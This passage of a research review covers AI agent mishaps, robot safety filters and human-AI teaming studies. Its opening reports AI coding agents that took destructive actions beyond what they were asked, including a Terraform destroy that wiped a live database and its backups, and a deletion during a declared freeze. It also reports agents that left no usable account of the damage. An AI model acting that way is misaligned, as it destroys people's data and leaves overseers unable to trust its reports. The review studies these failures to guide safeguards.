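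Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer and didn't notice that the agent had loaded it. The agent then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because that would be a simpler way to clean up. But the file described a live platform for online courses, so the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data 24 hours later.

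Requiring approval for the command would not have prevented this, because Grigorev saw the agent announce the command, thought it sounded logical and let it run. Checking the list of resources to be deleted might have prevented it. The most dependable limit would have been an account without permission to delete the live database or its backups. That would have stopped the command whatever Grigorev or the agent believed about the state file. If the live platform had been in a separate account, the agent could still have removed the duplicates.

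Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, though he notes that someone can turn it off from the command line. An agent with the same permissions could too. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, checks every night that he can restore one, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares this incident with the one at PocketOS and with a 2025 case in which an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. In all three, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived thanks to a system the agent couldn't reach. At PocketOS, one call could wipe the data and its backups without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's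 entire database* reports that the cloud provider has since extended a 48-hour delay on deletions, which gives people time to notice a mistake.

Kaya and colleagues also ran 9,468 trials in which six small language models did maintenance work on nine kinds of database. With default settings, the share of trials in which the agent permanently lost protected data ranged from 0% on Cassandra, which saves a copy before it empties or drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The share varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent had lost only a backup copy. Larger models may behave differently.

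Restricting the agents' permissions barely changed the loss of original data on four of the databases, because the restricted accounts could still delete individual rows. When Kaya and colleagues used a script to make 22 typical mistakes on four relational databases, the minimum backup that each vendor recommends was enough to restore every protected row that was lost. It is therefore worth having backups as well as restricted permissions. People can't rely on the agent to tell them that something needs restoring. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns.

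### What counts as reversible on a team

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents by reversibility into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4 for those that nobody can take back, such as sending a message to an outsider. An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full copy of that state and the authority to write it back, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By default, the agent asks a person before any action in R2 to R4, and unknown actions go into R4.

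A replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs tested when this rule would have required approval. In 29 runs, a successful attack on the agent could be linked to a particular action. The rule, which also tracks whether the agent has read data that it might leak, would have paused all 29 actions. A simpler rule that required approval for every action that changes something would have paused 18. The improvement came entirely from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the two rules would have triggered 1,904 and 1,895 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. That is a lot of interruptions for a busy team, and people who approve requests all day may start to do so without reading them.

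The classes also depend on judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original list, and most of the others were higher. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count people who might have seen a change.

Undoing an action can also do harm when several people share the work. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the other person's work along with the agent's change. A method that merged the versions kept both people's paragraphs when the edits were in different places, and left the file alone when they overlapped. Restoring the earlier state also caused a loss when the agent had created a database table. Dropping the table put the database back as it was before the agent acted, but deleted a row that someone had added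 since. An action that was easy to undo at first may no longer be once colleagues have built on it.

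## Keeping people safe when predictions about them fail

A robot that works near people has to keep them safe even when it predicts their movements wrongly. If it plans for every movement a person might make, though, it may be unable to do its job. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small drone crossing a room 3.66 metres square while someone walks about in it. The drone flies at up to 0.25 metres a second, so crossing takes about 15 seconds. The person walks at about 1 metre a second and can get from the middle of the room to any corner in under three seconds, so no route is safe against everything they could do.

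If the drone instead relies on a prediction that the person is heading straight for the door, it can cross quickly, but it may hit them if they turn back. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the designer choose an acceptable risk. Their drone rejects any route with an estimated collision risk above 1%. That estimate depends on the prediction, so the drone also needs to detect when the prediction is wrong.

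### Widening the forecast after a surprise

The drone predicts people with the Boltzmann formula, in which the rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably a person picks the better action. Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model fits. A low value may mean that the person is careless, but it may also mean that they are avoiding something the drone can't see. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule after each step the person takes:

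$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t;\, \beta)\; b_t(\beta).$$

Here $b_t(\beta)$ is the current probability of that value, and $u_t$ is the step the person took from position $x_t$.

Suppose someone is walking to a distant goal and can step forward, left, right or back. A step to the side makes the journey one step longer, and a step back makes it two steps longer. With $\beta$ at 3, the formula gives a 90.7% chance of a step forward, 4.5% for each side and 0.2% for a step back. With $\beta$ at 0, each direction has a 25% chance. The drone initially treats both values of $\beta$ as equally likely. Its preferred path is close behind the person, where a step back would cause a collision.

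| Steps seen so far | Probability that $\beta$ is 3 | Predicted chance of a step back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.6% |
| One forward | 78% | 5.6% |
| Three forward | 98% | 0.7% |
| Three forward, one left | 90% | 2.8% |
| Three forward, two left | 61% | 9.9% |

After the person takes three steps forward, the risk is below the 1% limit and the drone can pass behind them. One step to the left raises the risk above the limit again, so the drone has to keep clear. If the drone had kept $\beta$ fixed at 3, it would still estimate the risk at 0.2%. The real system also moves its beliefs slightly back towards equal probabilities between observations, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

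To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive drone with one that kept $\beta$ at 10 and another that kept it at 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two and arrived sooner. In the last test, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which the drone did not expect. All three drones kept similar distances from people, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

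Surprisingly, the drone with $\beta$ at 0.05 came closer to people at the spill, even though its predictions were treated as the least reliable. One possible reason is that a person who steps at random makes little progress in any direction. After 16 random steps they are typically about 4 steps from where they started, whereas someone walking with a purpose is 16 steps away. This kind of very uncertain forecast can therefore miss where a purposeful person will be, so it cannot replace planning for the worst case.

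The drone's risk estimate is also optimistic, because it uses the highest risk at any one moment instead of the risk over the whole route. If the risk is 0.9% at each of ten moments, the drone accepts the route, even though the total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues reply that the drone constantly replans and can change course as the estimated risk rises. They also assume that people don't react to the drone, and replayed recordings can't test that assumption.

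*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the idea to a neural network that predicts how other cars will move. When the predictions fit badly, the method widens the range of steering and acceleration it allows for. It then computes every position the other car could reach within that range, which avoids the problem with random steps. In the paper's example, a human driver makes a U-turn that the network did not predict. The robot car detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would have without the adjustment, and stops in time.

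### The safety filter and its worst case

A safety filter checks each action that the robot's ordinary policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. The designer first defines a safety margin $g(x)$ for every state $x$, such as the distance between robot and person minus the smallest distance allowed. A failure is any state where the margin is negative. The filter also has to know how small the margin could become later, which it gets from a recursion. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives it in this form:

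$$V(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, g(x),\ \max_{a^R}\, \min_{a^H}\, V\bigl(f(x, a^R, a^H)\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

The function $f$ gives the next state after the robot's action $a^R$ and the person's action $a^H$. The robot picks the safest action, and we assume the person responds in the worst possible way. The robot can therefore guarantee that the margin never falls below $V(x)$. If $V(x)$ is negative, the person could cause a failure whatever the robot does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

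Suppose a hospital cart is approaching a doorway, and someone could step out at any moment and stand there. The cart can slow by 1 metre per second each second. If it brakes fully from 3 metres per second, it travels 2 metres in the next second and 1 metre in the second after that, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If the doorway is only 2 metres ahead, the current margin is 2 but $V$ is −1, because even with full braking the cart stops 1 metre past the doorway.

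The filter lets the ordinary policy act as long as the next state has a high enough value, and otherwise switches to the safest action. If the cart is 6 metres from the doorway, it may keep its speed for another second, because it will then have exactly the 3 metres it needs. A second later, the filter makes it brake. The filter works the same way during and after the policy's training.

Computing $V$ exactly means storing a value for every combination of positions, speeds and other variables. Hu puts the practical limit at seven variables. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$ by having a simulated robot play against a simulated person who tries to cause a failure. The network can make mistakes, so the guarantee no longer holds automatically.

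### Taking the robot's beliefs into account

The recursion above assumes that the person could do anything at every future step and that the robot will never learn more about them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, show how much extra space this can require, using a simulated car that meets someone crossing the road. The person is either a pedestrian, who can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or someone riding a Segway (an upright two-wheeled scooter), who can move at up to 8 metres per second but only in one direction. A filter that allows for both must guard a 10-metre stretch for the next second alone. If it could rule out the Segway, 4 metres would be enough.

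Hu and colleagues add the robot's belief $b$ about the person's type to the state, which becomes $z = (x, b)$. The recursion is then

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\, g(x),\ \max_{a^R}\, \min_{a^H \in\, U(z)}\, V\bigl(F(z, a^R, a^H)\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

The set $U(z)$ contains every action open to any type whose probability, in the robot's belief, passes a threshold, which is 20% in this example. The function $F$ updates the robot's belief as well as everyone's position, so the calculation accounts for what the robot will have learned by each later step. The recursion also accounts for the possibility that an unlikely type becomes likely again, which would return its actions to the set.

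The robot can also act in order to learn. In one simulated encounter with a robot car, a person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider to hide which they were. The car turned left, and the person responded with a movement that only a pedestrian could make. The car could then safely turn right and pass in front of them.

The table compares this belief-space filter with a policy that assumes the most likely type is correct and one that always guards against every type. The first figure is the share of 1,000 simulated encounters that ended in failure (a collision or leaving the road). The figure in brackets also includes encounters in which the car had not finished after ten seconds.

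| Simulated person | Trusts the likeliest type | Guards against every type | Belief-space filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks or rides roughly towards a goal | 10.3% (10.3%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |
| Tries to cause a failure, using only actions in $U(z)$ | 40.7% (40.7%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Tries to cause a failure, using any action | 62.5% (62.5%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |

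Guarding against every type left most encounters unfinished, even with a person who meant no harm. It also sometimes failed, because all three policies relied on neural networks. In a smaller version of the problem that Hu and colleagues could solve almost exactly, guarding against every type never failed. The belief-space filter also never failed when its assumption held, and it took an average of 4.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for guarding against every type.

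That assumption is that the person never does something only a dropped type would do. In the last row, the person breaks it, and the filter's failure rate rises from 5.7% to 36.4%. A person can break it without meaning to deceive. A Segway rider moving at walking pace looks like a pedestrian, so the probability the car assigns to the person being on a Segway may fall to 10%. The filter then plans for the person to move at most 2 metres in the next second, but the rider may cover 8 metres.

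A lower threshold makes this less likely but the car more cautious. At zero, the filter again guards against every type. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by checking the robot's inferences against a large set of recordings. For a team, these recordings should include people whose behaviour changes partway through, because the inference is most likely to fail with them.

### What a test without failures proves

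Hu later measured how often wrong beliefs make the filter fail. He simulated 20,000 ten-second encounters in the pedestrian-or-Segway example, with a person trained to cause failures. Of these, 438 ended in failure, few enough to certify with 99.999% confidence that the filter is safe at least 97.34% of the time. In 475 encounters the person did something that the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure, compared with about 0.5% of the other encounters.

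Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the robot's inference would hold throughout the encounter. The car uses the belief-space filter only if the classifier predicts that it will. Otherwise, the car returns control to the driver or uses a more cautious filter if it has one. In a new set of 20,000 encounters that passed this check, 107 ended in failure, and the certified safety level rose to 99.21%. The classifier rejected about 5% of starting situations. Reaching the same certified level with a larger safety margin everywhere would have required rejecting considerably more.

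These certificates come from a formula that also works for tests with real robots. If a robot fails in $k$ of $N$ independent trials, the tester can conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that its failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, provided that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were $\epsilon$. For a test with no failures, the formula becomes

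$$(1-\epsilon)^N \le \delta.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 0.1%, the smallest $N$ that satisfies this is 688. So 688 independent trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence. A test plan that allows one failure needs 920 trials. To support a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the robot would have to complete 6,905 trials without a failure.

The trials must be independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the robot. In the previous section's handover example, the risk of injury was about 0.11% when the worker reached in early 1% of the time. A robot with that risk has about an even chance of completing 688 trials without a failure. If workers later reach in early 20% of the time, the same robot's risk rises to about 2%, twice the limit that the test supported.

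Repeating the test with the same few people also provides weaker evidence than it appears to. If 688 handovers involve only eight workers, and each worker either always or never reaches in early, the test has sampled only eight habits. If none of the eight workers has a failure, we can conclude with the same 99.9% confidence only that at most 58% of workers have a habit that makes the robot fail.

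Hu's certificate has a similar limitation. It assumes that using the filter doesn't change how encounters unfold, and it applies to one simulated person with a fixed policy. Hu argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures than this one. That is reasonable for people who move in ways the simulated person could, but the test provides no evidence about movements the simulation leaves out, such as a pedestrian breaking into a run.

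### Setting the margin from past errors

Hu's certificates are an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past results to put limits on future ones. These methods don't assume that errors follow a particular distribution. For instance, a designer could record 99 errors in predicting where a person will be, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the 95th as the robot's safety margin. The next error will then be within the margin with a probability of at least 95%, if it arises under the same conditions as the others.

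In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) use a version that limits the average amount by which errors exceed the margin. They add the margin to a simple safety filter called a control barrier function, which slows the robot's approach as it gets closer to a person. A small neural network adjusts the margin to the situation, so the robot keeps further away from people whose next movement is harder to predict.

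The method was tested only in simulation. In one test, the robot moved through crowds whose behaviour came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. In another, it met a single oncoming person who might pass on either side.

| Margin for prediction errors | Collisions in crowds | Reached goal in crowds | Collisions head-on | Reached goal head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
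| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adaptive | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

With the fixed margin, the robot reached its goal in only 14% of the head-on encounters, which illustrates the freezing problem. The adaptive margin avoided most of the collisions and still let the robot finish most of the time. However, Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that they missed their 99% safety target because the network does not always choose the right margin. Their theorem also covers only single time steps. A head-on encounter lasts 80 steps, so if violations were independent, a 99% guarantee at each step would leave only about 45% of encounters without a violation.

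The method can also fail if people behave differently from those in the recordings. There was no robot among the recorded pedestrians, so the data can't show how people react to one.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) let a robot adjust to its prediction errors as it works. The robot uses a world model, a neural network that predicts a compressed description of what its cameras will see next. At each step, the robot compares the prediction with what it observes and updates a set of possible errors. The filter evaluates a proposed action by the worst outcome those errors could produce, so it intervenes sooner when the errors are larger.

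In their experiments, the set is designed so that 20% of errors fall outside it. It initially covers the smallest 80% of recent errors. A miss raises this coverage from 80% to 84%, and each error that falls inside the set lowers it by one percentage point, so four good predictions cancel one miss. The designer also caps the set's size, because otherwise the filter might guard against physically impossible situations.

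Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. Their filter intervened in time, but the existing filters they tried did not. One of these measured uncertainty by how much several predictions differed, and it failed because the predictions were all wrong in the same way. Designers who use such differences to detect errors should therefore also compare the predictions with what happens.

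They then tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter rescued about twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative.

None of the tests involved people, and Cao and Bansal say the method does not guarantee safety. The method limits how often prediction errors exceed the set, but the 20% of steps when they do could include the most dangerous ones. The robot also has to observe an error before it can respond. It may respond in time to a floor that is slippery for several seconds, but too late to a worker who suddenly reaches towards a moving arm.

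### The separation distance in factories

Factories often use a safety rule that doesn't depend on what a worker is trying to do. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance between the worker and the robot, and the robot slows or stops if it is too close to brake in time. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes the specification as the first comprehensive framework for safe human-robot collaboration. The international standards body ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, the current standard for industrial robot workplaces, which has a binding annex on separation distance.

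*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the 2016 specification's formula for the distance:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person could move before the robot stops. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ is a margin for how far a person might reach in before the sensors detect them. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

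Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the person moves at 1.6 metres per second and that the robot reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. They use a margin $C$ of 0.25 metres. A robot approaching the person at 1 metre per second then takes 0.4 seconds to brake, so without the two measurement terms the distance is

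$$1.6 \times (0.15 + 0.4) + 1 \times 0.15 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2.5} + 0.25 = 1.48 \text{ metres}.$$

At 2 metres per second, the robot would need 2.87 metres. The distance also depends on the reaction time, which must include the longest time the software could take, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. If a neural network that tracks people usually responds in 0.15 seconds but sometimes takes 0.5, then at 1 metre per second the robot needs 2.39 metres instead of 1.48.

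This rule also assumes that people move no faster than a certain speed, so someone who runs at the robot will get closer than the formula allows. But a designer can check how fast workers move without knowing what they want or how they make decisions. The assumption is easier to defend in the workplaces the standard covers, which exclude the public and contain only working adults, than on a road where some people ride Segways.

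The rule makes close teamwork difficult. With these values, the robot can't move towards a person who is less than 0.49 metres away, so it couldn't place a part in someone's hand. For such tasks, the standard describes *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but limits how hard the robot can strike or press. This protects people even when every prediction about them is wrong, but it suits only tasks that a weak or slow robot can do.

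Even when people and robots can stay apart, the separation rule can waste a lot of time. Parma and colleagues replayed recorded human movements around a simulated robot arm for 15,000 seconds. With the standard rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 rounds of its task. They built a filter that measures how quickly the person is speeding up or slowing down and predicts how close they will come while the robot brakes. With a version of the filter that let the arm leave its planned path to avoid the person, the arm completed 994 rounds.

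This filter also depends on a prediction, since it assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant for the fraction of a second the robot takes to stop. Parma and colleagues rely on the 0.25-metre margin to absorb any error, and repeat the calculation 500 times a second. But suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second has just reached the point where it must start braking, and the person's acceleration towards it rises by 2 metres per second squared. By the time the robot has stopped, the person will be 0.30 metres closer than predicted, which is more than the margin.

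The version that completed 994 rounds also strayed far from its path when avoiding people. Parma and colleagues warn that such detours could make an arm hit nearby equipment or confuse the person working beside it. They therefore built another version that slows down along its path and can stray only a limited distance from it, which reduced the average deviation by 63%. A worker can more easily keep clear of an arm that slows down on a familiar path than one that swerves off it.

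## How people learn what a machine teammate will do

A robot arm that keeps to the same path is easier to work beside only once the worker has learned that path. People build their mental model of a machine (what it can do, when it fails and what it will do next) mostly by working with it. Someone driving a tank beside a learning agent needs all three parts of that model. If the agent can hit moving targets, the driver can leave those to it. If it tends to fire on neutral tanks among trees, the driver should keep it out of the woods. If it always passes rocks on the left, the driver can avoid a collision by passing on the right.

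### Beliefs, trust and reliance

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn when a machine fails. They consider a machine that recommends an action $h(x)$ in each case $x$, while a person makes the final decision. The machine's *error boundary* is the function that says whether each recommendation is right:

$$f(x, h(x)) \in \{\text{right},\ \text{wrong}\}.$$

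The person's mental model is a guess at $f$, based on the features of the case that the person can see, which may differ from those available to the machine. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a machine advises a doctor on which patients need a costly outpatient programme to keep them from returning to hospital. The doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their medication, and the machine may have more recent test results. If the machine's errors depend on something the doctor can't see, they will look random to the doctor even if they follow a strict rule.

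People can trust a machine without knowing much about it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues use a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They also distinguish poor *calibration*, which is trusting the machine more or less than its overall ability deserves, from poor *resolution*, which is trusting it in the wrong situations.

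Reliance is whether a person acts on the machine's advice. People rely on the machine too much when they accept wrong advice and too little when they reject correct advice. The same person can do both within an hour, so raising or lowering their trust overall would fix one problem and worsen the other.

### Learning the pattern of a machine's errors

To see how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which workers inspect objects on an assembly line for defects. An assistant called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. The worker can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. They generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't identify defects unaided and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

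If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting is worth $4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16$ cents, which is positive only when $p$ is above 80%. Suppose Marvin is right about exactly 80% of objects. A worker who knows only this figure has perfectly calibrated trust but earns nothing on average, whether they accept every answer or compute every answer themselves. A worker who also knows that all the errors are on small circles accepts everything else and earns $3.20 per 100 objects.

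Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for each version of the game and told them after every decision whether it was right. On average, workers gradually came closer to the best possible play. One worker's record shows how uneven this learning can be. Marvin failed on small circles, but the worker at first learned to override it only on small red ones. After losing money several times on small blue circles, the worker learned to override Marvin on those too, then slipped again on a small red one. The worker took about 45 rounds to treat all small circles alike.

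Teams scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern. Workers did better when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two such combinations. They did worse as the number of visible features grew, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

Workers' choices also depended on how consistent the errors were. In some versions, Marvin was always right about objects outside the pattern but failed on only 85% or 70% of those inside it. Nearly all workers still made the best choice by the end, though Marvin's occasional correct answers inside the pattern slowed their improvement. When Marvin failed on 85% of objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout.

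The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting is worth only 1 cent, so workers who computed everything lost little and had less reason to work out the pattern. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried but failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

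Still, the experiment gives a designer a reason to accept a slightly less accurate machine. Suppose machine A is right 90% of the time and its errors follow no pattern, while machine B is right 85% of the time and always fails on small circles. With the payoffs above, a worker who accepts everything earns $2.00 per 100 objects with A and $1.00 with B. A worker who knows B's pattern earns $3.40. B is better if the worker catches more than about 42% of its errors without rejecting good advice. A is safer for a worker who will use the machine only a few times or never finds out which answers were wrong. Updates complicate the choice because a new version can fail where people had learned to rely on the old one.

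### A partner people can't read

When a person and an agent take turns, the person also has to predict the agent's next action and work out why it took the last one. This matters a great deal in Hanabi, where a hint is useful only if the partner understands it. Siu and colleagues compared two agents in two-player Hanabi. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, with a training method designed to prevent private codes. Other-Play had the best published results with unfamiliar partners. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, in varying order, without knowing which was which.

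The scores did not differ significantly ($p = 0.709$). But in direct comparisons people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, thought it understood them better, and rated it the more reliable partner and the better player. Only mental workload had no clear winner, and that measure can mislead. Some players found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One player said "I gave him information and he just throws it away" after Other-Play ignored several hints.

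Three people reached 24 out of 25 points with Other-Play, but all three said they strongly preferred SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the other agent, while the 10 less experienced players rated the agents similarly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts save effort by recognising familiar situations, and that they lose this advantage when a partner plays by other conventions. Other-Play's training assumes a partner who was trained in the same way, and some versions still developed private codes, such as a colour hint that means "discard your fifth card". Siu and colleagues expect experts to be the first to use a new system at work, so the people least satisfied with it may decide whether anyone else gets to use it.

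With 29 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in scores. It also compared only two agents, so it couldn't show whether players disliked learned partners in general or just this one. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents, so people can like a learned partner. Other-Play and a similar agent again received low ratings, although they had the best scores of the eight when paired with a mixed pool of other programs.

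The team's score was only weakly related to how people rated their partner. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders seem to have mattered disproportionately. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable. Agents rarely played a card when they had enough information to tell it was unplayable, but these plays accounted for 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card.

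Siu and colleagues calculate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card it knows to be playable lowers its score by 9 points on a 35-point teamwork scale. This estimate calls for caution because, apart from the random player, the agents' rates ranged only from 0 to 0.5%, so a full percentage point is well outside the range people experienced with those agents. The study also had only eight agents, which differed in many ways at once, although 241 people took part.

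These ratings also measure how well people *felt* they understood their partner, so a player may call an agent predictable and still be wrong about its next move.

### When advice makes a team worse than its better member

Most experiments on human-AI teams are about advice rather than joint action. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever member did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

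When people were better than the machine, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the machine was better, the team fell short of the machine alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice about it.

The two examples, fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds, fit this idea. With the reviews, a person could have matched the team's score by following the machine on a random 78% of them and using their own judgment on the rest, so the score isn't evidence that people knew when the machine was wrong. With the birds, the team did better than either the person or the machine alone, which randomly choosing between their answers could not achieve. Those people must have had some idea of when to rely on the machine.

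The type of task also mattered. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member when they chose among fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they beat their better member by 0.19, though this gain was not statistically significant by itself. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average.

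### Feedback and explanations

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback. The worker who took about 45 rounds to learn about small circles had feedback every time, so someone like that would have been unlikely to learn even a simple pattern in a typical study.

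Berger and colleagues then compared synergy, the team's result relative to its better member, in experiments with and without feedback.

| Condition | Number of comparisons | Synergy, in standard deviations | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
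| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows differ the most. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This is plausible, since an explanation can make wrong advice as convincing as right advice if people never learn which advice was right. Bansal and colleagues point out that an explanation may also describe how a system works without showing when it fails, and that reading it may take as long as doing the task.

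But the table can't show that feedback caused the better results. None of the studies assigned people at random to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between different experiments, with different tasks, machines and participants. Researchers interested in learning will probably give feedback and also choose tasks with something to learn, and teams might do well at those tasks even without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the studies, and the direction of the result didn't change. This makes those features less likely explanations, but it can't rule out a difference that nobody recorded, such as how easily people could recognise the machine's errors. The row for explanations with feedback also rests on 24 comparisons from at most ten papers, and its interval includes zero.

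A better experiment would give everyone the same task and machine, randomly assign who gets feedback and who gets explanations, and compare the groups after they have had time to learn. Most existing studies report only an average over all trials, which mixes early mistakes with later skill. In three studies with more detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people came to follow a better machine only when they had useful signals to learn from.

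At work, feedback is often late or missing. A doctor may learn weeks later that a patient has returned to hospital, or never learn it if the patient goes to a different hospital. The designer of an advice system for such a job could let people practise on old cases with known outcomes before they start.

### Advice that repeats what the person already knows

Even someone who knows how accurate the machine is can misjudge how much its advice adds. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray that favours a fracture by 4 to 1, while the patient's lack of pain counts against one by 6 to 1. Together they put the odds of a fracture at 4 to 6, a 40% chance. A program that has looked only at the X-ray then reports a fracture because of the same shadow. The report adds no new evidence, but a radiologist who treats it as a second opinion counts the shadow twice and gets odds of 16 to 6, or a 73%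 chance.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. The person's evidence is $\ell_H$ and the machine's is $\ell_A$, both measured as the logarithm of the odds. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

$$\hat\ell = \ell_H + \hat\beta\,\ell_A,$$

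where $\hat\beta$ represents trust. It is 1 for someone who gives the machine's evidence full weight and less for someone who discounts it. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Kong and colleagues prove that a weak enough machine makes such a person less accurate than they would be alone whenever

$$\lambda > 1 - \hat\beta/2.$$

With full trust, this can happen once the person already has more than half of the machine's evidence. With half trust, the overlap has to be above 75%, so some distrust protects a person who counts shared evidence twice. But it also means the same person gains less from a machine that has a lot of new evidence.

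The harm in the model is usually small. In one example, the person alone is right 76% of the time, the machine is right 65% of the time, and their overlap is 90%. If the person ignores the overlap and trusts the machine fully, their accuracy falls to 75.1%. If they trust it halfway, their accuracy is 75.8%, and if they allow for the overlap correctly, it is 76.1%. Improving the machine can also lower the team's accuracy, but in this example only by a fraction of a percentage point, and a machine about as good as the person would help again.

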